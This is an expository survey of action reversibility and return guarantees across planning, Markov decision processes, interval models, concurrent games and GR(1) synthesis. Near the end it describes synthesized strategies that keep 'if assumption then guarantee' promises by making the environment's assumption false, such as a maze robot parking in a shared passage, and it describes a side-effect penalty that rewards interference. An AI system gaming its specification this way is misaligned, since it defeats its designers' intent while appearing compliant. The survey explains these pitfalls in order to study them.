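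Strong reversibility is harder because the reverse policy must work for every outcome of every action it uses, so a single path is not enough. Deciding it is at least as hard as strong cyclic planning, because any planning task can be turned into a question about undoing an action. The proof adds a blank state and two actions to the task. The first action leads from the blank state to the start of the task, and the second leads from the goal to the blank state. The first action is then strongly reversible exactly when the task has a strong cyclic solution. The upper bound comes from solving a separate planning task for each starting state. There may be exponentially many of these tasks, each taking exponential time, but the total time is still exponential.

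When a single strong policy has to serve every starting state, solving the tasks separately is no longer enough, because two reversals may pass through the same state and need different continuations, and the policy sees only the present state. Checking a given policy takes at most exponential time, so the problem is in NEXPTIME, the class of problems whose solutions can be guessed and then verified in exponential time. The number of candidate policies is larger than exponential, so trying them one by one would take more than exponential time. Med and colleagues could neither find an exponential-time algorithm nor prove that there is none. The independence of the partial policies makes them hard to combine, and it also seems to hinder a proof that the problem is as hard as anything in NEXPTIME.

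Real software often describes actions in a general form, such as "load any package onto any truck". Testing such a *schema* once would avoid testing every combination of package and truck. *On Action Reversibility in Lifted Planning* (Morak, Chrpa and colleagues, 2026) examines this for actions with a single outcome. If the condition φ on the starting states can be any formula of first-order logic, no algorithm can decide in general whether a schema is reversible. With a fixed set of objects, the problem is decidable but EXPSPACE-complete, so it can take exponential memory. Testing for universal uniform reversibility is only PSPACE-complete. A schema has this property exactly when one of its instances does, provided that different variables stand for different objects.

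### How much a reversal may cost

An action can be reversible in any of these senses even if nobody would want to undo it. Canonaco and colleagues therefore assign a positive cost to every action and consider how much a reversal costs.

The *weak budget* of an action is found by taking the lowest-cost path back that could occur from each starting state and each outcome of the action. The budget is the largest of these costs, so it covers the action's worst outcome but assumes good luck during the reversal. The *strong budget* assumes bad luck during the reversal as well. It is the cost of the highest-cost path that the reverse policy permits, with the policy chosen to make that cost as low as possible. Any strong budget is therefore enough for a weak reversal, and an action's exact strong budget is never smaller than its exact weak budget.

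A cyclic reverse policy, like any plan with a loop, has no maximum cost, so the strong budget is unbounded if every strong policy has a cycle. If some strong policy has no cycle, the agent can guarantee its return to the earlier state at a known maximum cost. Canonaco and colleagues do not compute an average cost, because their models contain no probabilities.

The robot's building has an example of every case. Each of its actions costs 1 here.

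| Action | Weak budget | Strong budget |
|---|---|---|
| Go from H to S | 1 | 1 |
| Go from H to C | 1 | unbounded |
| Go from H to L | 1 | no strong policy |
| Try the door at C | 1 | 1 |
| Ride the lift at L | irreversible | irreversible |
| Wait in the cellar | 0 | 0 |

The weak budget is the same for the corridor, the door and the lift, so it doesn't reflect the risk of ending up in the cellar. Trying the door has a strong budget of 1 even though the robot does not control the door. Undoing the attempt means being at C again, and after the attempt the robot is either still at C or at H, from which it can walk back.

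The main example in the paper is an agent that shops online for somebody. It searches for a suitable item, puts it in the cart and places the order. Returning an item that has already shipped costs 10, and every other action costs 1. Adding an item to the cart can fail if the product becomes unavailable, and the agent then has no candidate and must search again.

The attempt to add an item has a strong budget of 1, because one step is guaranteed to restore the earlier state whether or not the attempt succeeded. If it succeeded, the agent removes the item from the cart. If it failed, the agent searches again and has a candidate as before.

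An order may or may not have shipped by the time the agent wants to undo it. If it hasn't, the agent cancels it, searches for the item and adds it to the cart, at a cost of 3. If it has, the agent must return the item before searching and adding, at a cost of 10 + 1 + 1 = 12. The weak budget is therefore 12. But adding the item to the cart may fail, and each failure requires another search and another attempt. With n failures, the total cost after shipping is 12 + 2n, so the cost of the paper's reverse policy has no finite bound. If half of the attempts succeeded, the average cost after shipping would be 14, but the model doesn't include a probability of success.

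The cost is unbounded because undoing requires restoring the exact state, with the item back in the cart. A customer who regrets an order probably only wants to be rid of it. If home is the state with no candidate and no order, the agent can force a return with a single action, at a cost of 10 for a shipped item and 1 otherwise. The strict definition of undoing can make an action look harder to recover from than it is, just as a robot that had to return to one particular charger could guarantee less than one that could use any of them.

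Canonaco and colleagues also work out how merging two policies affects the budget. Merging weak policies never raises the budget above the larger of the two original budgets, and may lower it, since the new instructions can create a shortcut. For strong policies that share no states, the merged budget is exactly the larger of the two. If one of them is cyclic, the merged policy has no finite bound, although reversals from the other policy's starting states keep their finite bound.

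### Reversal in twenty benchmark domains

To see how often these cases occur, Canonaco and colleagues examined 1,871 actions from 20 domains that researchers use to compare planners. Each action has particular objects filled in. They took the collection from the 2024 study, which had used one problem from each domain.

Their method looks for universal and uniform reversal in a restricted space that contains only the variables in the action's precondition and the other actions that involve only those variables. Of the 1,871 actions, 693 change a variable that is not in their precondition, so they cannot have a strong universal uniform policy and the search did not apply to them. For each of the other 1,178, one planner searched for the lowest-cost path back from each outcome. For 900 of these, it found a path back from every outcome, and a second planner then searched for the strong policy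 with the lowest worst-case cost. A separate test looked for irreversible actions.

| Result | Actions |
|---|---|
| Weak reversal found | 900 |
| – with a finite strong budget | 383 |
| – with a cyclic strong policy only | 506 |
| – with no strong policy | 10 |
| – with strong policies that could not be merged | 1 |
| Irreversible | 158 |
| Unclassified | 813 |

Most of the reversible actions in the table have no bound on the budget needed to reverse them, but 504 of the 506 cyclic cases come from a single domain, Zeno Travel, which is about air travel. In the other 19 domains, 383 of the 396 weakly reversible actions (97%) have a finite strong budget, and 282 of those 383 come from just two domains, Miner and Spiky Tireworld. These proportions reflect the composition of the benchmark, and there is little reason to expect them among the actions of a real agent.

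The restricted search also limits what the individual results prove. A policy found in the restricted space works in the full domain, so a finite budget is guaranteed to suffice, though it may be higher than necessary because an unrestricted policy might find a route that needs less. A result of "cyclic only" or "no strong policy" holds only for the restricted space, and the full domain may contain a policy with a finite bound. The 813 unclassified actions may or may not be reversible. In Blocks World, 185 of 190 actions remain unclassified because they fail the condition on the precondition, but an agent that remembers the earlier state may well be able to reverse some of them.

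With a cost of 1 per action, the median weak budget is 5 and the median strong budget is 1, although no single action has a strong budget smaller than its weak one. The strong median is lower because the two medians cover different sets of actions. The weak median covers all 900, including the 504 from Zeno Travel, whose weak budgets average 7.19. The strong median leaves out those 504 because none of them has a finite strong budget. Without Zeno Travel, the average weak budget is about 1.07, compared with 1.02 for the finite strong budgets. In eight domains, including Miner and Islands, every weakly reversible action has a finite strong budget and the two averages are identical, so guaranteeing a return there requires no larger budget than making one possible.

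The budgets also depend on the costs assigned to actions. In a second version of the experiment, an action has a higher cost if it involves more variables, and in a third, the cost also increases with the number of possible outcomes. The classification of the actions stayed the same, but the mean weak budget rose from 4.5 to 17.2 in the second version and 19.6 in the third. All three sets of costs are artificial, and Canonaco and colleagues say that real costs should reflect factors such as time, resources, risk and effort for the user. A budget would help to decide, for example, whether an agent should ask a human first only if it were based on such costs.

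A test that takes less computation can often rule out a low budget without finding the exact number of steps needed to return. It computes a lower bound on that number and rejects the action if the bound exceeds the budget. With a budget of one step, the test rejected 788 of the 1,178 eligible actions, and with a budget of ten steps it rejected 64. An action that passes may still be impossible to reverse within the budget.

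The running times do not follow the theory in any simple way. In the 2026 experiment, the weak search averaged 46 milliseconds per action and the strong search about 4.2 seconds, which the paper attributes to a planner not optimised for speed. In 2024, with other planners and without costs, the strong search was faster, taking 48 milliseconds against the weak search's 156.

### Differences from the 2024 results

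Med and colleagues' first published results looked simpler. Of the 888 actions they found to be weakly reversible, 885 were also strongly reversible, and the other three had strong policies that could not be merged. Four domains show what has changed since then.

| Domain | 2024: weak | 2024: strong | 2026: weak | 2026: finite strong | 2026: cyclic only | 2026: no strong policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
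| Zeno Travel | 504 | 504 | 504 | 0 | 504 | 0 |
| Beam Walk | 6 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Forest | 4 | 4 | 10 | 6 | 0 | 4 |
| First Responders | 22 | 22 | 28 | 28 | 0 | 0 |

The two studies agree on Zeno Travel. The 504 actions are strongly reversible under the 2024 definition, which allows cyclic policies. The later study also reports that the policies it found for these actions have no finite worst case.

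The original verdicts for Beam Walk and Forest were wrong. Canonaco and colleagues report that an erratum to the 2024 paper has changed the strong classifications in both domains to weak only, which matches their own results. They do not explain what caused the error.

The two experiments also differ in which actions they include. The earlier software removed actions that change nothing, such as driving a fire engine from a place to the same place. The later study keeps them, which adds six actions in Forest and six in First Responders. All twelve have a budget of 0 because there is nothing to undo. In Forest, these six are the only actions with a finite strong budget, and the other four have no strong policy.

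The same filter had a more serious effect on actions that *sometimes* change nothing, because it deleted the outcome in which they fail. In the robot's building, it would delete the transition from C back to C. The door in the model would then open at every attempt, so the robot would seem able to force a return that actually depends on fairness, and going to C would have a strong budget of 1 instead of an unbounded one.

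## Return with a stated probability, against chance and against opponents

The notions of return so far depend only on which outcomes are possible, not on how likely they are. Under them, a lift that goes down to the cellar once in ten rides is no different from one that goes down nine times in ten. If the model includes probabilities, one can ask for the best chance of getting home that the robot can secure.

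### The highest return probability

The usual model of an agent that faces only chance is a *Markov decision process* (MDP). Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, define one as a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and, for each action a available in a state s, a probability P(s, a, t) of moving to each state t. Once a strategy fixes the action in every state, a Markov chain remains, and this chain reaches home with a definite probability. The *highest return probability* v(s) is the largest probability of getting home from s that any strategy achieves. Memory and coin tosses cannot raise it, so it is enough to compare memoryless strategies. It equals 1 at home, and everywhere else

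v(s) = maxₐ Σₜ P(s, a, t) · v(t).

Suppose the robot's door opens on half of all tries. Then v(C) = ½ · 1 + ½ · v(C), so v(C) = 1. The average number of tries n satisfies n = 1 + n/2, so n = 2. Suppose also the lift reaches H on nine rides in ten. Then v(L) = 0.9 + 0.1 · v(X). The equation for the cellar is v(X) = v(X), which any number satisfies. The correct value is 0, because the return probabilities are the *smallest* solution of the equations. So v(L) = 0.9.

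The highest return probability, v(s), is above zero exactly where EF home holds. If a path of k steps leads home and every transition on it has a probability of at least p, the robot can choose the actions on that path and get home with a probability of at least pᵏ. If no path leads home, the probability is zero under every strategy. If v(s) = 1, the robot has a strategy for almost-sure return, because some strategy achieves the maximum. In the building, this is true at H, S and C, where the robot also has a strong cyclic plan. The probability adds information to the earlier classification only at L.

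The last step needs a finite model. *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games* (2022) points out that an MDP with infinitely many states may have no best strategy. An agent might then have strategies that bring its chance of return as close to one as it likes, but none that makes it exactly one.

A robot that returns from each ride with probability 0.9 is much less likely to return every time if it rides every day. The probability that it returns from ten rides in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for robots that learn without anybody resetting them, gives the general rule that if the risk of entering a trap never falls below some fixed positive number per step, the probability of having avoided every trap shrinks to zero as the number of steps grows.

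### Proofs that someone else can check

The program that computes a return probability may contain bugs or make rounding errors. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore make it produce a *certificate*, a set of numbers that a much simpler program can check state by state. The robot's chance of returning from each state s is proven to be at most x(s) if x is 1 at home and the right-hand side of the equation above, computed with x, never exceeds x(s).

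Proving that the chances are at least x(s) requires more than the equations, because the false claim x(X) = 1 satisfies the equation for the cellar. A certificate for a lower bound therefore also contains a distance r(s) from home, which must be finite wherever x(s) is above zero. This rules out the false claim, since the distance in the cellar would have to be one greater than itself, which no finite number can be. Chatterjee and colleagues verified the soundness of these certificates with the proof assistant Isabelle and built the method into Storm, a model checker for probabilistic systems.

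A *ranking supermartingale* is a simpler certificate for almost-sure return under a fixed strategy. It assigns every state a number V(s) ≥ 0 such that, from every state except home, the expected value of V after the next step is lower by at least some fixed amount. For a building without the lift and the cellar, V(H) = 0, V(S) = 1 and V(C) = 2 work. A try at the door from C lowers the expected value from 2 to ½ · 0 + ½ · 2 = 1. Akshay, Bansal and Mahla show in *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) that a finite MDP has a ranking supermartingale if and only if the strategy returns with probability one from every state. When it does, the average number of steps to home works as V. A single cellar rules out any such function, even if the robot never goes there, so one has to remove the unreachable states first.

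In an infinite model, return can be almost sure even though the average time to return is infinite, and then no ranking supermartingale exists. For example, if the robot's list of jobs grows or shrinks by one with probability ½ each, it becomes empty with probability one, but the average wait is infinite. *Complete Certificates for Long-Run Average Costs* (2026) covers this case with a rule that uses one function that never increases on average and another that measures the remaining distance. In this example, the number of jobs can serve as both functions. For chains with countably many states, the rule can prove almost-sure return whenever it holds. *Formal Reasoning about Performance Models* (2026) has a similar rule for more general state spaces.

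All of this assumes that somebody knows the probabilities. Akshay and colleagues ask what an observer can establish by watching the system run. A door that rarely opens looks like a locked one until it opens. If it opens on one try in a thousand, the observer needs 2,995 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it open at least once, and the number grows without limit as the probability of opening approaches zero. Akshay and colleagues conclude that no number of samples calculated in advance from the model's size is enough to find a certificate, or even to check one supplied by someone else.

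The obstacle disappears if the observer knows a lower bound on every nonzero probability, though the observer can't learn that bound from the tries themselves. With a bound of 0.01, 299 tries at the door give at least a 95% chance of seeing any particular outcome that can occur there.

### Exploring without getting lost

A reinforcement learning agent learns what its actions do by trying them, so it may enter a trap before learning that the trap exists. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, observed that most exploration algorithms avoided this problem by assuming *ergodicity*, which means that every state can be reached from every other under some policy. Under this assumption, "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". The assumption fails for a helicopter that can crash and for the robot's building.

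Moldovan and Abbeel required that the agent be able to return, instead of assuming it. The agent has a *belief*, a probability distribution over the MDPs it might be in. It explores until somebody recalls it at a random time, then switches to a return policy. The exploration policy is *δ-safe* if some return policy brings the agent back to its home state with probability at least δ. This probability covers the exploration, the way back and the agent's uncertainty about which MDP it is in. They did not insist on δ = 1, because in most environments some very unlucky sequence of events can break the system.

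Whether an action is safe can depend on how often the agent takes it, so a list of safe actions, though easier to use, would not be enough. With δ = 0.8, the robot may plan two rides in the lift, since both succeed with probability 0.81, but not three, since all three succeed with probability 0.73.

Averaging over the possible worlds and planning for the average can also overstate the chance of return. Suppose the robot thinks it equally likely that the door always opens and that it never does. On average, each try has a one-half chance of success, and in an MDP with that probability the robot gets home almost surely. In reality, it has a 50% chance of being stuck outside forever. Return also isn't guaranteed just because a return policy exists in every possible world, since the robot may not know which policy to follow, as in the two corridors that looked alike.

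Linear programming finds the highest return probability for one known MDP in polynomial time. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that the problem is NP-hard when the agent has a belief over many MDPs, so nobody expects an efficient algorithm that always solves it. Their proof can be pictured as a robot that must pass through one of three doors at each checkpoint on its way home. Hidden switches determine which doors open, and the same switch may open some doors when it is on and others, at different checkpoints, when it is off. The robot considers all settings of the switches equally likely. Deciding whether any setting leaves a way home means solving 3SAT, a standard hard problem about whether a logical formula can be made true.

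The theorem as stated is about whether a δ-safe policy exists. In this construction, the agent could stay at home, which is perfectly safe, so a δ-safe policy always exists. The proof shows that it is hard to check one particular outing, and even to find out whether its return probability is above zero. In a known MDP, finding that out only requires checking whether a path leads home.

Moldovan and Abbeel avoid the hardness by using a stricter condition that they can check efficiently. They plan with the average probabilities but subtract a penalty wherever the belief is uncertain, so the result never overstates the true return probability. They tested this in a simulation of a rover on a two-by-one-kilometre area of Mars, using height data from orbit. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5, so it could easily get trapped in a crater. The table shows how much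 the rover's uncertainty about the terrain, measured as entropy, fell in 15,000 steps.

| Required return probability | Reduction in uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The rover learned more when the requirement was lower, but it learned least with no requirement, because it soon got stuck in a crater. It did as badly when it planned for the average world without the penalty, even with a requirement of 0.98. These results come from one patch of terrain, so the exact ratios mean little. The more interesting finding is that caution can help exploration, and results from random grid worlds in the same paper support it.

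Later researchers tried to learn returnability directly from experience. *POLAR* (2026) lists three approaches: Eysenbach and colleagues (2017) learned a value for how well the agent can reset itself, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021) learned which observations usually come before others, and Thananjeyan and colleagues (2021) learned to recognise zones from which the agent should start to recover. *REVERSAL-BENCH* describes a weakness of relying on the order of events. When an object has fallen out of a robot's reach and lies still, every observation is the same, so the sequence looks the same forwards and backwards. This is also true of an object safely at rest.

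Recent work on safe exploration has gone back to searching a model, though the agent learns part of the model as it explores. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) adds a newly discovered state to the safe set only if the agent can get from there to states already known to be safe, in one or more steps. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) allows chance to throw the agent off course, provided that the agent stays among safe states and still has a path back from wherever it ends up. This is close to a strong cyclic plan, and the paper uses the same reasoning about repeated chances to argue that the expected time to return is finite.

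### Late or never

A learning agent usually works with a single score, and designers often want that score to reflect both whether the agent can return and how soon. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the reachability of a state y from a state x as

R(x; y) = max E[γᴺ],

where N is the number of steps the agent takes to reach y, the maximum is over policies, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. A path that never reaches y contributes zero. With γ = 1, R is the highest probability of ever reaching y, the same quantity as v above. With γ below 1, a late arrival counts for less than an early one.

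For the door, R(C; H) = γ(½ + ½R(C; H)). With γ = 0.9, this gives 0.45/0.55, or about 0.82. The lift needs one step and works nine times in ten, so it scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The two scores are almost identical, even though the robot at the door is certain to get home, possibly after a short wait, while the robot at the lift has a one in ten chance of never coming back.

| Discount factor | Door | Lift |
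|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.72 |

With a discount factor below 8/9, the lift scores higher than the door. With a factor close to 1, the door scores clearly higher, but the score hardly reflects delay. With no discount, a door that opens once in a thousand tries scores 1, the same as a door that is always open. Any single score weighs delay against loss at some rate, and choosing a discount factor sets that rate, even if no one has considered what it should be for a cellar.

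Krakovna and colleagues wanted to penalise an agent for unnecessary side effects. An obvious penalty is 1 − R for returning to the starting state, but they show that this can make the agent interfere with other people. In one of their test environments, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer has eaten it, nobody can restore the starting state, so the agent has a reason to take the dish off the belt. They therefore compare the present state with the one that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing instead of taking its last action.

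The simple penalty also reaches its maximum as soon as return is impossible, whether the agent has broken one vase or a hundred. *Relative reachability* instead measures how much harder it has become, on average, to reach each state of the model. If γ = 1 and the robot is in the cellar when it could have been at H, it can reach only one of the five places. From H it could have reached all five with probability one, including the cellar if it rode the lift often enough, so the penalty is 4/5.

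This penalty measures how many options the robot has lost, not whether it can return home. If the cellar had another 95 rooms that the robot could reach, it would have lost only four states out of a hundred, and the penalty would fall to 0.04, even though the robot still couldn't get home. Relative reachability may be a reasonable measure of side effects, but a low penalty doesn't show that the agent can return to any particular state.

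### When the probabilities are uncertain

Someone who has watched the door for a week may know only that its chance of opening lies within some range. An *interval MDP* gives a lower and an upper limit for each probability. The environment can use any values within these limits, possibly different ones at each visit, so a guarantee has to hold for the worst of them.

Suppose the door's chance may be anything from 0 to 0.5. The environment can then keep the robot from ever getting home from C by choosing 0 every time. If the chance is always at least 0.01, return is almost sure and takes at most a hundred tries on average. Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026) prove that this holds generally in *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes*. They call an interval MDP *stable* if every transition has either a lower limit above zero or an upper limit of zero. The environment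 cannot remove any transition from a stable model, so tests for probability one give the same answers as in an ordinary MDP. In an unstable model, the environment can remove transitions, which changes the graph and makes the problem a game.

*Qualitative Analysis of ω-Regular Objectives on Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm for a wider class of uncertain models. It first finds the states from which the agent can keep its chance of getting home above zero whatever probabilities the environment chooses. The robot fails this test in the cellar and, if the door's chance may be zero, also at C. The algorithm removes the failing states and any state from which the environment can give the agent a positive chance of entering them whatever the agent does, then repeats the test on the remaining states. It removes the lift because the lift can lead to the cellar,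 but keeps H because the robot can choose the corridor there. H, S and C remain if the door's chance is at least 0.01, but only H and S remain if it may be zero. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, given an efficient way to test a single step.

Whether an interval includes zero may depend more on how the model was built than on the door. Bahmani and colleagues note that some methods for deriving intervals from data produce limits of zero and others avoid them. *Multi-objective Robust Strategy Synthesis for Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2017) excludes zero by definition for every transition in the model. Anyone who uses this definition therefore assumes that the door sometimes opens, which may be what they wanted to find out.

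The result also depends on a software setting. According to *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026), Storm can resolve the uncertainty either in the policy's favor (cooperative) or against it (robust). For a door with a chance between 0 and 0.5, the highest return probability from C is 1 under the cooperative setting and 0 under the robust one.

A borderline case arises when the chance of getting home on each try is above zero but has no positive lower limit. If the chance is unknown but never changes, the robot gets home almost surely. If it can change between tries, it could be 0.005 on the first try, half that on the second, and so on. These chances add up to 0.01, so the robot gets home with a probability of at most 0.01. By starting lower, the environment can bring this probability arbitrarily close to zero, but never to zero. *Qualitative Reachability for Open Interval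 Markov Chains* (Sproston, 2018) gives polynomial-time tests that recognise such cases, where a probability can get arbitrarily close to 0 or 1 without reaching it.

### Moving at the same moment

So far, an opponent could always see what the robot did before responding. If both move at the same moment, the robot can gain from being unpredictable.

Suppose two doors lead home. In each round, the robot tries one door while a guard holds one shut, and neither sees the other's choice beforehand. No fixed sequence of doors guarantees a return, because the guard might hold shut the door the robot tries in every round. But if the robot chooses by tossing a fair coin each round, it gets through with probability ½ whatever the guard does, so it eventually gets home with probability 1.

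de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman (2007), in *Concurrent Reachability Games*, use a game of this form, with snowballs and windows, to separate two of three degrees of winning:

- *Sure* winning: the player has a strategy that always reaches the target, whatever the opponent does. This is forced return.
- *Almost-sure* winning: the player has a strategy that reaches the target with probability one against every opponent.
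- *Limit-sure* winning: for every ε > 0, the player has a strategy that reaches the target with a probability greater than 1 − ε against every opponent.

In the limit-sure case, the strategy may depend on ε, and there may be none that works for every ε. In an earlier, 1998 version of the paper, de Alfaro and colleagues list the settings in which the distinctions disappear. If the players take turns and nothing is random, all three degrees coincide. In MDPs and in turn-based games with chance, almost-sure and limit-sure winning coincide. In a finite game, those two can differ only if the players move simultaneously.

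### Hide or run

A player is hiding behind a hill and wants to get home. The opponent has a single snowball. In each round the player hides or runs, and at the same moment the opponent waits or throws.

| | Opponent waits | Opponent throws |
|---|---|---|
| Player hides | another round | snowball wasted, player can go home |
| Player runs | player is home | player is hit and loses |

Suppose the player runs with probability ε in each round. If the opponent never throws, the player eventually runs and gets home with probability one. If the opponent does throw, the player loses only by running in that very round, which has probability ε. So the player gets home with a probability of at least 1 − ε. Kiefer, Mayr and colleagues (2024), in *Memoryless Strategies in Stochastic Reachability Games*, work out the exact figure for an opponent who throws with probability x in each round. The probability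 P of getting home satisfies

P = ε(1 − x) + (1 − ε)x + (1 − ε)(1 − x)P.

The terms stand for a successful run, a wasted snowball and another round. If ε and x are both above zero, the solution is

P = 1 − xε / (ε + x(1 − ε)).

This is lowest for x = 1, when the opponent throws at once, and then it is exactly 1 − ε.

The player can therefore secure a 99% chance of getting home with ε = 0.01 and 99.9% with ε = 0.001, but not 100%, so getting home is limit-sure but not almost-sure. A player who never runs may wait forever. Any other strategy has a first round in which the player runs with positive probability. An opponent who knows the strategy can wait until that round to throw, so the player loses with positive probability.

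A stronger guarantee takes longer to achieve. Against an opponent who never throws, the player waits 1/ε rounds on average, which is a hundred for a 99% guarantee and a thousand for 99.9%. The delay can be far longer in more complicated games. *Strategy Improvement for Concurrent Reachability and Safety Games* (2012) cites a proof that winning can take "doubly-exponential patience", meaning that some moves may need probabilities so small that writing them as decimals takes a number of digits exponential in the size of the game.

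The opponent in this argument knows the player's strategy, but does not need to. *Beyond Optimality* (2026) shows that a single opponent strategy can keep every player's probability of winning below one. Suppose the opponent throws in round k with probability 1/(k + 1)². These are the shrinking chances of the damaged lock, so if the player always hides, there is a probability of ½ that the snowball is never thrown. A player who plans to run in round k loses with probability 1/(2k(k + 1)), which is 1/4 in the first round and 1/220 in the tenth. Waiting longer lowers this risk but never removes it. Throwing with the same probability x in every round would not work, because the player can hide until the opponent throws if x is above zero, and run at once if x is zero. The opponent has to keep count of the rounds, which fits a result of de Alfaro and colleagues that preventing an almost-sure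 win can require infinite memory.

For finite games, they also give algorithms for all three degrees. Finding the sure-winning states takes linear time, and finding the almost-sure or limit-sure winning states takes quadratic time. As with the door, the result depends only on which probabilities are zero and which are one.

The guarantee of 1 − ε holds only if the opponent cannot see the run in time to throw. An opponent who sees it in time will wait while the player hides and hit the player when they run. The player's best chance of getting home then drops from nearly one to zero, even though the table of moves is the same. An opponent who could predict the player's random numbers would have the same advantage.

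### Writing the guarantee as a formula

ATL has no way of stating a return probability. The 1998 paper proposed an extension, Randomized ATL, that distinguishes sure, almost-sure and limit-sure success. For thresholds in between, people use *rPATL*, short for probabilistic alternating-time temporal logic with rewards. In this logic,

⟨⟨robot⟩⟩ P≥0.99 [F home]

means that the robot has a strategy that gets it home with a probability of at least 0.99, whatever the other players do. Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems*, give the example of control software that can stop a vehicle safely with probability at least 0.99 "regardless of the actions of other road users". They extended the model checker PRISM-games to games with simultaneous moves. It can also construct a strategy that achieves the guarantee.

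In the hide-or-run game, the formula is true for the player with any threshold below 1, such as 0.99, but false with P≥1. The *value* of the game, the limit of what the player can secure, is still 1, so a program that only compared the value with the threshold would wrongly accept P≥1.

For an unlimited number of rounds, Kwiatkowska and colleagues use value iteration, which computes the best guarantee for one round, then for two, and so on, until successive results barely change. In hide-or-run, let vₙ be the best guarantee for n rounds, counting the player as home once the snowball is wasted. The player does best by choosing the probability of hiding that makes waiting and throwing equally good for the opponent. This gives vₙ₊₁ = 1/(2 − vₙ) with v₀ = 0, so the guarantees are ½, ⅔, ¾ and in general n/(n + 1). They approach 1 but never reach it, so a program that stops early reports a value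 below 1.

For a fixed number of rounds the calculation is exact, and rPATL can state the deadline as well:

⟨⟨player⟩⟩ P≥0.99 [F≤99 home]

is true, since 99/100 is just enough. With 98 rounds the best the player can guarantee is 98/99, or about 0.9899, and the formula is false.

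## What to ask for when a return cannot be forced

The robot at C cannot force a return. Its owner may not know how likely the door is to open, or whether the people behind it will ever let a robot through. The owner can still require the robot to get home if the environment behaves as assumed, to do the best it can, or to always keep at least one possible path home.

### Return on a condition

*Reactive synthesis* means constructing a strategy automatically from a logical specification. The specification usually has the form "if the assumptions about the environment hold, so do the guarantees". For the robot, it could be

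GF open → GF home,

which means that if the door is open infinitely often, the robot is at home infinitely often. The model now has to record the door's position, so C becomes two states. From C-open, a try leads to H. From C-shut, it leads to C-open or back to C-shut, depending on the people at the door.

This specification belongs to a class called *Generalized Reactivity(1)*, or GR(1). A GR(1) specification consists of a game graph with the permitted moves and a condition of the form

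(GF a₁ ∧ … ∧ GF aₘ) → (GF g₁ ∧ … ∧ GF gₙ).

Synthesis from arbitrary linear-time formulas takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. *Fully Generalized Reactivity(1) Synthesis* (Ehlers and Khalimov, 2024) explains that GR(1) needs only exponential time in the number of yes-or-no variables, and polynomial time if that number is fixed. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) gives the time as quadratic in the size of the graph. GR(1) excludes some natural requirements, such as requiring the robot to eventually stay at home forever.

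With one assumption and one guarantee, the search is

νZ. μY. νU. ((home ∧ Pre(Z)) ∨ Pre(Y) ∨ (¬open ∧ Pre(U))).

Without its last part, this is the earlier search for states from which the robot can return infinitely often. The last part allows the robot to wait while the door is shut. C-open is added to the set because it is one step from home. C-shut is added with it, because a robot there will next be either at C-open or still in front of a shut door. The cellar is never added, because the door can open infinitely often while the robot is down there, and L is therefore left out too. The robot can thus meet the specification at H, S and C, the same places where it can return under fairness. But the specification depends on a claim about one particular door, and the owner can discuss that claim with the people who use the door.

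Assuming that two conditions are each absent infinitely often does not guarantee that they are ever absent together. *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts* (Narter, Zhao and Incer, 2026) specifies an emergency-braking system that stops the car when an obstacle is within 10 metres (the urgent condition), slows it down between 10 and 15 metres (the warning condition), and must let it move infinitely often. An earlier specification assumed that each condition was absent infinitely often, but this can be true while the two conditions alternate for ever and the car never moves. Narter and colleagues therefore assume that both are absent *at the same moment* infinitely often. Similarly, a robot that needs two doors open at once would need the assumption that both are open at the same moment infinitely often.

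Designers can also write exceptions into the guarantee. Maoz and Ringert (*Spectra*, 2019) wanted a Lego forklift to keep delivering cargo, but obstacles could block it again and again. They weakened the requirement so that, infinitely often, the forklift drops its cargo, an obstacle blocks it, or somebody has pressed the emergency button. This concedes a lot, because a forklift that something blocks briefly once a day meets the requirement even if it never delivers anything.

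### Keeping the promise by breaking the assumption

An "if … then" statement is true whenever its first half is false. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare this to a coach who promises to win a match if no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

Synthesis tools do produce such strategies. Majumdar and colleagues describe a maze of six cells in which a robot has to keep visiting two opposite corners, and a moving obstacle is assumed to keep visiting the other two. Both must use the same passage, so the robot could wait until the obstacle has gone through. Instead, the tool slugs constructed a strategy in which the robot parks permanently in the passage or in one of the obstacle's corners. This stops the obstacle from completing its rounds, which makes the assumption false, so the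 robot no longer has to visit its own corners.

The same could happen at C if the door opened towards the robot and the robot could hold it shut by leaning against it. A robot that leaned against the door forever would satisfy GF open → GF home without getting home.

GR(1) tools commonly use a stricter reading of the implication, under which the system must obey its step-by-step rules for as long as the environment has obeyed its own. Bloem and colleagues point out that this stops a system from breaking a rule now and relying on its ability to make the environment break one later. The stricter reading doesn't help with GF home, because a robot that stays away from home doesn't break that guarantee at any particular moment.

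Bloem and colleagues also discuss how designers can check in advance whether the environment can make the assumption true whatever the system does. This is a synthesis problem with the roles of system and environment swapped. If people can push the door open even when the robot leans on it, no strategy of the robot's can make the assumption false. The check is rather strict, since the maze fails it even though a good strategy exists there.

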